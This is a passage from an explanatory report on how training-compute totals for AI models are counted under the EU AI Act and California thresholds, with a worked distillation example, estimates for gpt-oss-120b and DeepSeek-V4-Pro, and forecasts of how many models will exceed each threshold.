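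| Synthetic text | – | 1.0 | – | – | 1.0 |
| Soft labels | – | – | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Abandoned runs | – | – | – | – | 4.0 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | – | – | 60 |
| **Total** | **8.4** | **10.4** | **9.4** | **11.4** | **76.4** |
| Above the European threshold? | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The European columns leave out the soft labels because the Commission doesn't mention the compute used to run a teacher. The Commission's general rule suggests that this compute should count, which would raise the two totals to 12.4 and 11.4. Publishing the synthetic text therefore gets the developer below the threshold only if the developer can also justify leaving out the soft labels.

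Erben and colleagues get 11.4 in a different way, by leaving out the reusable synthetic text and adding the soft labels. If the teacher had written 2 trillion tokens of text instead of labelling that many, their total would fall to 9.4 and the Commission's would rise to 12.4. Their 20% allowance could also lower the reported total to 9.4. The soft labels make up 17.5% of the 11.4, so the developer could certify them as minor and leave them out, unless the authority asked for them.

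Casper and colleagues would count all 76.4, because the developer trained the teacher itself. If it had downloaded the teacher from another company, they would leave out the 60 and count 16.4. Neither figure reaches California's threshold, so the dispute over what to count doesn't affect this model there.

### Which choices matter most

Training the teacher model accounts for 79% of the largest total. The Commission lets developers leave out both this compute and the compute from abandoned runs, so the result in Europe depends on much smaller amounts.

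The compute for the model's weight updates is 1.6 short of the European threshold. Counting the soft labels alone puts the model above it, while the rollouts and the synthetic text do so only if both are counted. Of the eight ways to include or exclude these three items, five put the model above the threshold. The Commission expressly addresses only the synthetic text.

The choice of rule can matter far more than the 30% error the Commission accepts. With that margin, an estimate of 8.4 ranges from 5.9 to 10.9, less than a factor of two, whereas the totals in the table differ by a factor of nine. Nearly all of that difference comes from the teacher's training. Without it, the largest total is 16.4, about twice the smallest, and the choice of rule matters about as much as the margin. Better records can reduce measurement error, but a developer with exact figures would still have five totals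 to choose from.

The teacher itself may also fall outside the rules. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, argues that this leaves room to dispute whether the duties apply to a model that a company never intends to release. In the example, a teacher at six times the threshold could stay inside the company while its student went on sale with a reported total of 9.4. The Commission's broad idea of a model's lifecycle might let it treat teacher and student as one model, but that argument is untested.

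### Equal totals, different abilities

A second developer could train the same 100-billion-parameter design on 14 trillion tokens, with no reinforcement learning and no teacher. Its weight updates would also take 8.4 × 10^24 operations. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, training on 14 trillion tokens instead of the first model's 12 trillion lowers loss by about 0.8%. The first developer used the same amount of compute as those extra 2 trillion tokens for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used a somewhat larger share of R1-Zero's compute for reinforcement learning, and the model improved greatly at competition mathematics. The first model would probably be much better at mathematics, and the second might know slightly more facts.

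The wider European count separates these two models, because the first model's total rises to 10.4 while the second's stays at 8.4. Counting everything gives the first model a total of 76.4, but a third, large model could use that much compute on pre-training alone and have the same total. The large model would have more than ten times the first model's pre-training compute, so its loss before any reinforcement learning should be about 11% lower. The European count gives all three models different totals, but it would give the first model the same total as one that used 10.4 on pre-training alone.

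Released models differ in a similar way. To test how well benchmark scores indicate training compute, Epoch AI used them to estimate the compute of models for which it was known. DeepSeek-V2, trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25, scored like one trained with 2.6 × 10^25. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so two models trained with the same compute can easily perform like models whose compute differs severalfold.

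### Released models near the European threshold

Small differences in compute estimates can matter, as with Inflection-2.5, a 2024 language model from the American company Inflection. Inflection said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24, the same as the invented model's weight updates. But Epoch lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25, the amount Inflection reported for its predecessor, because the newer model does better on a range of benchmarks. This assumes that better scores require at least as much compute, but efficient training methods can achieve them with less.

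OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, is probably well below the threshold of 10^25 operations if only its own training counts. According to OpenAI's model card, the training run took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. In 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would have performed at most 7.5 × 10^24 operations, or 2.6 × 10^24 at 35% utilisation. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would double both figures, but crossing the threshold would still have required 67% utilisation, more than language model training typically achieves.

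The architecture-based method gives a reason to suspect that even 2.6 × 10^24 is too high. The model uses about 5.1 billion parameters per token, so that much compute would have been enough to train it on about 86 trillion tokens, over twice as many as DeepSeek used for its V4 models. OpenAI says only that it trained the model on "trillions of tokens". It may have trained a small model for an unusually long time, run the chips well below 35% utilisation, or counted reinforcement learning in the chip-hours.

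The chip time for the training run doesn't show whether a larger model supplied data or labels. If one with 200 billion active parameters did, it would have had to process or write more than 18 trillion tokens to raise the total from 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to the European threshold of 10^25. Counting the larger model's own training would add much more. For example, Epoch estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so if it had been the larger model, including its training would put gpt-oss-120b at more than four times the threshold. OpenAI did reuse GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous biological material from the training data, but Casper and colleagues exempt safety measures of this kind.

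DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much closer to the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and left only 3 × 10^23 for everything else. In the last stage of training, which DeepSeek calls on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers and learns from specialist versions of itself. For each token, the model uses 2 FLOP per active parameter to write it and 6 to update its weights, and a specialist of the same size uses another 2 to assess it. At that rate, the total passes 10^25 after about 600 billion tokens, or about a trillion if only weight updates count.

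Whether the compute used to train the specialists counts depends on how DeepSeek combined them. The Commission exempts the training of a teacher used in distillation but counts the training of models whose weights a developer merges. If training the specialists took 2 × 10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek had averaged their weights, V4-Pro's total would be at least 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. Because DeepSeek distilled them instead, their training appears to be exempt, although both methods are meant to pass the specialists' skills to one model.

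As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have publicly disputed its model's classification under the AI Act or disclosed a training compute total to settle it. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk were sent additional questions, which implies that the AI Office already has a working view of which providers belong in that group. But Huxiu notes that the Commission has not published the full list of the more than thirty companies that received requests. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the extra duties without identifying any models subject to them. Any disagreement over a total near 10^25 could therefore be happening in private.

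### How many models each threshold will cover

Most models will not be near the threshold, but the number above it is growing quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed several compute thresholds. They projected the world's total AI compute, assigned 30 to 40% of it to training released models, and divided that compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

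| Training compute above | Models by end of 2026 | Models by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of models subject to European duties may be lower than these counts, because some companies release their models only outside Europe and a video generator may not qualify as a general-purpose model.

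Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its interval. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to the same years. The forecasts also depend on how developers divide their compute. When Kumar and Manning assumed that smaller models would get a larger share, the median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 rose from 165 to 359.

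Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar figure of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Its central forecast for 2030 is 235, with a range of 61 to 528. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database of notable models, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. Epoch also counts a base model and its later versions as one model, as with DeepSeek-V3 and R1, so a law that counted them separately would cover more models.

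Anthropic recently disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. This suggests that developers may not be crossing that threshold as fast as the forecasts assume, though one company's models can't establish how many models exceed it overall. In 2025, Epoch estimated that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labelled the estimate speculative.

### What a different count would do to the numbers

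The forecasts count compute fairly narrowly, since Epoch's figures leave out supporting work such as generating synthetic data. Interpolating between Kumar and Manning's medians on a logarithmic scale gives a rough estimate of how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP if a new rule changed every model's total by the same factor.

| Change in every model's total | Above 10^26 by end of 2026 | Above 10^26 by end of 2028 |
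|---|---|---|
| Divided by three | 7 | 48 |
| None | 24 | 81 |
| Multiplied by three | 42 | 114 |
| Multiplied by nine | 73 | 160 |

The largest total for the invented model is nine times the smallest. Multiplying other models' totals by nine would put nearly every model now above the European threshold above California's as well. Dividing every total by three would reduce the number of models forecast to exceed the European threshold in 2026 from 77 to about 44.

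The number of models above the threshold on Epoch's list is also sensitive to how compute is counted. By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and could give compute figures for 25 of them. Halving those figures would drop nine of the 25 below the threshold, and quartering them would drop 19. Epoch also named 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out, so counting modestly more compute could push many of them above it.

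Changing the counting rule would affect models unevenly. Counting rollouts would raise the totals of models with extensive reinforcement learning, and counting teacher models' compute would raise the totals of small student models most. The set of models above the threshold could change even if their number stayed about the same.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Every total for the invented model would then fall below the threshold. They also suggest linking the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning expect developers to release 14 to 16 models each year through 2028 that use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute.

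A relative threshold also makes the choice of counting rule matter less. If a new rule tripled every total, the largest run would triple too, and the same models would qualify. But a rule that changed totals unevenly could still change which models qualify. For example, a small student model that inherited its teacher's compute could move from far below the threshold to above it.

### Whether developers have adjusted to the thresholds

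The argument that companies will change their methods to stay below a threshold is based on incentives, and the main studies of these thresholds contain no documented example. Erben and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that plans a release around a training technique the definition leaves out, but the regulator changes the definition before the model is ready. Kumar and Manning suggest that companies might avoid releasing models in places where the rules apply, but they don't identify a company that has done so.

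If developers were adjusting to the threshold, an unusual number of models would have totals just below 10^25 FLOP and few would have totals just above it. Public estimates are too imprecise to show such a pattern, since an average error of a factor of 2.2 can move a model from 7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25. Most of the models on Epoch's list also came out before the European duties applied. Exact totals from developers would make it possible to check for the pattern, provided they had all counted the same things.

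DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute could easily be 3% below the threshold by coincidence, though a result that close would invite suspicion. DeepSeek seems to have chosen the amount of data for the whole series. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that DeepSeek trained the much smaller V4-Flash on almost the same amount of data, 32 trillion tokens, although this took only about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

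Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which runs against the expected incentive because it would cover more of its own models than the 10^26 in California's law. But a company can also have commercial reasons to support a stricter threshold, since the duties also fall on its competitors, and the recommendation doesn't show how Anthropic plans its training runs.
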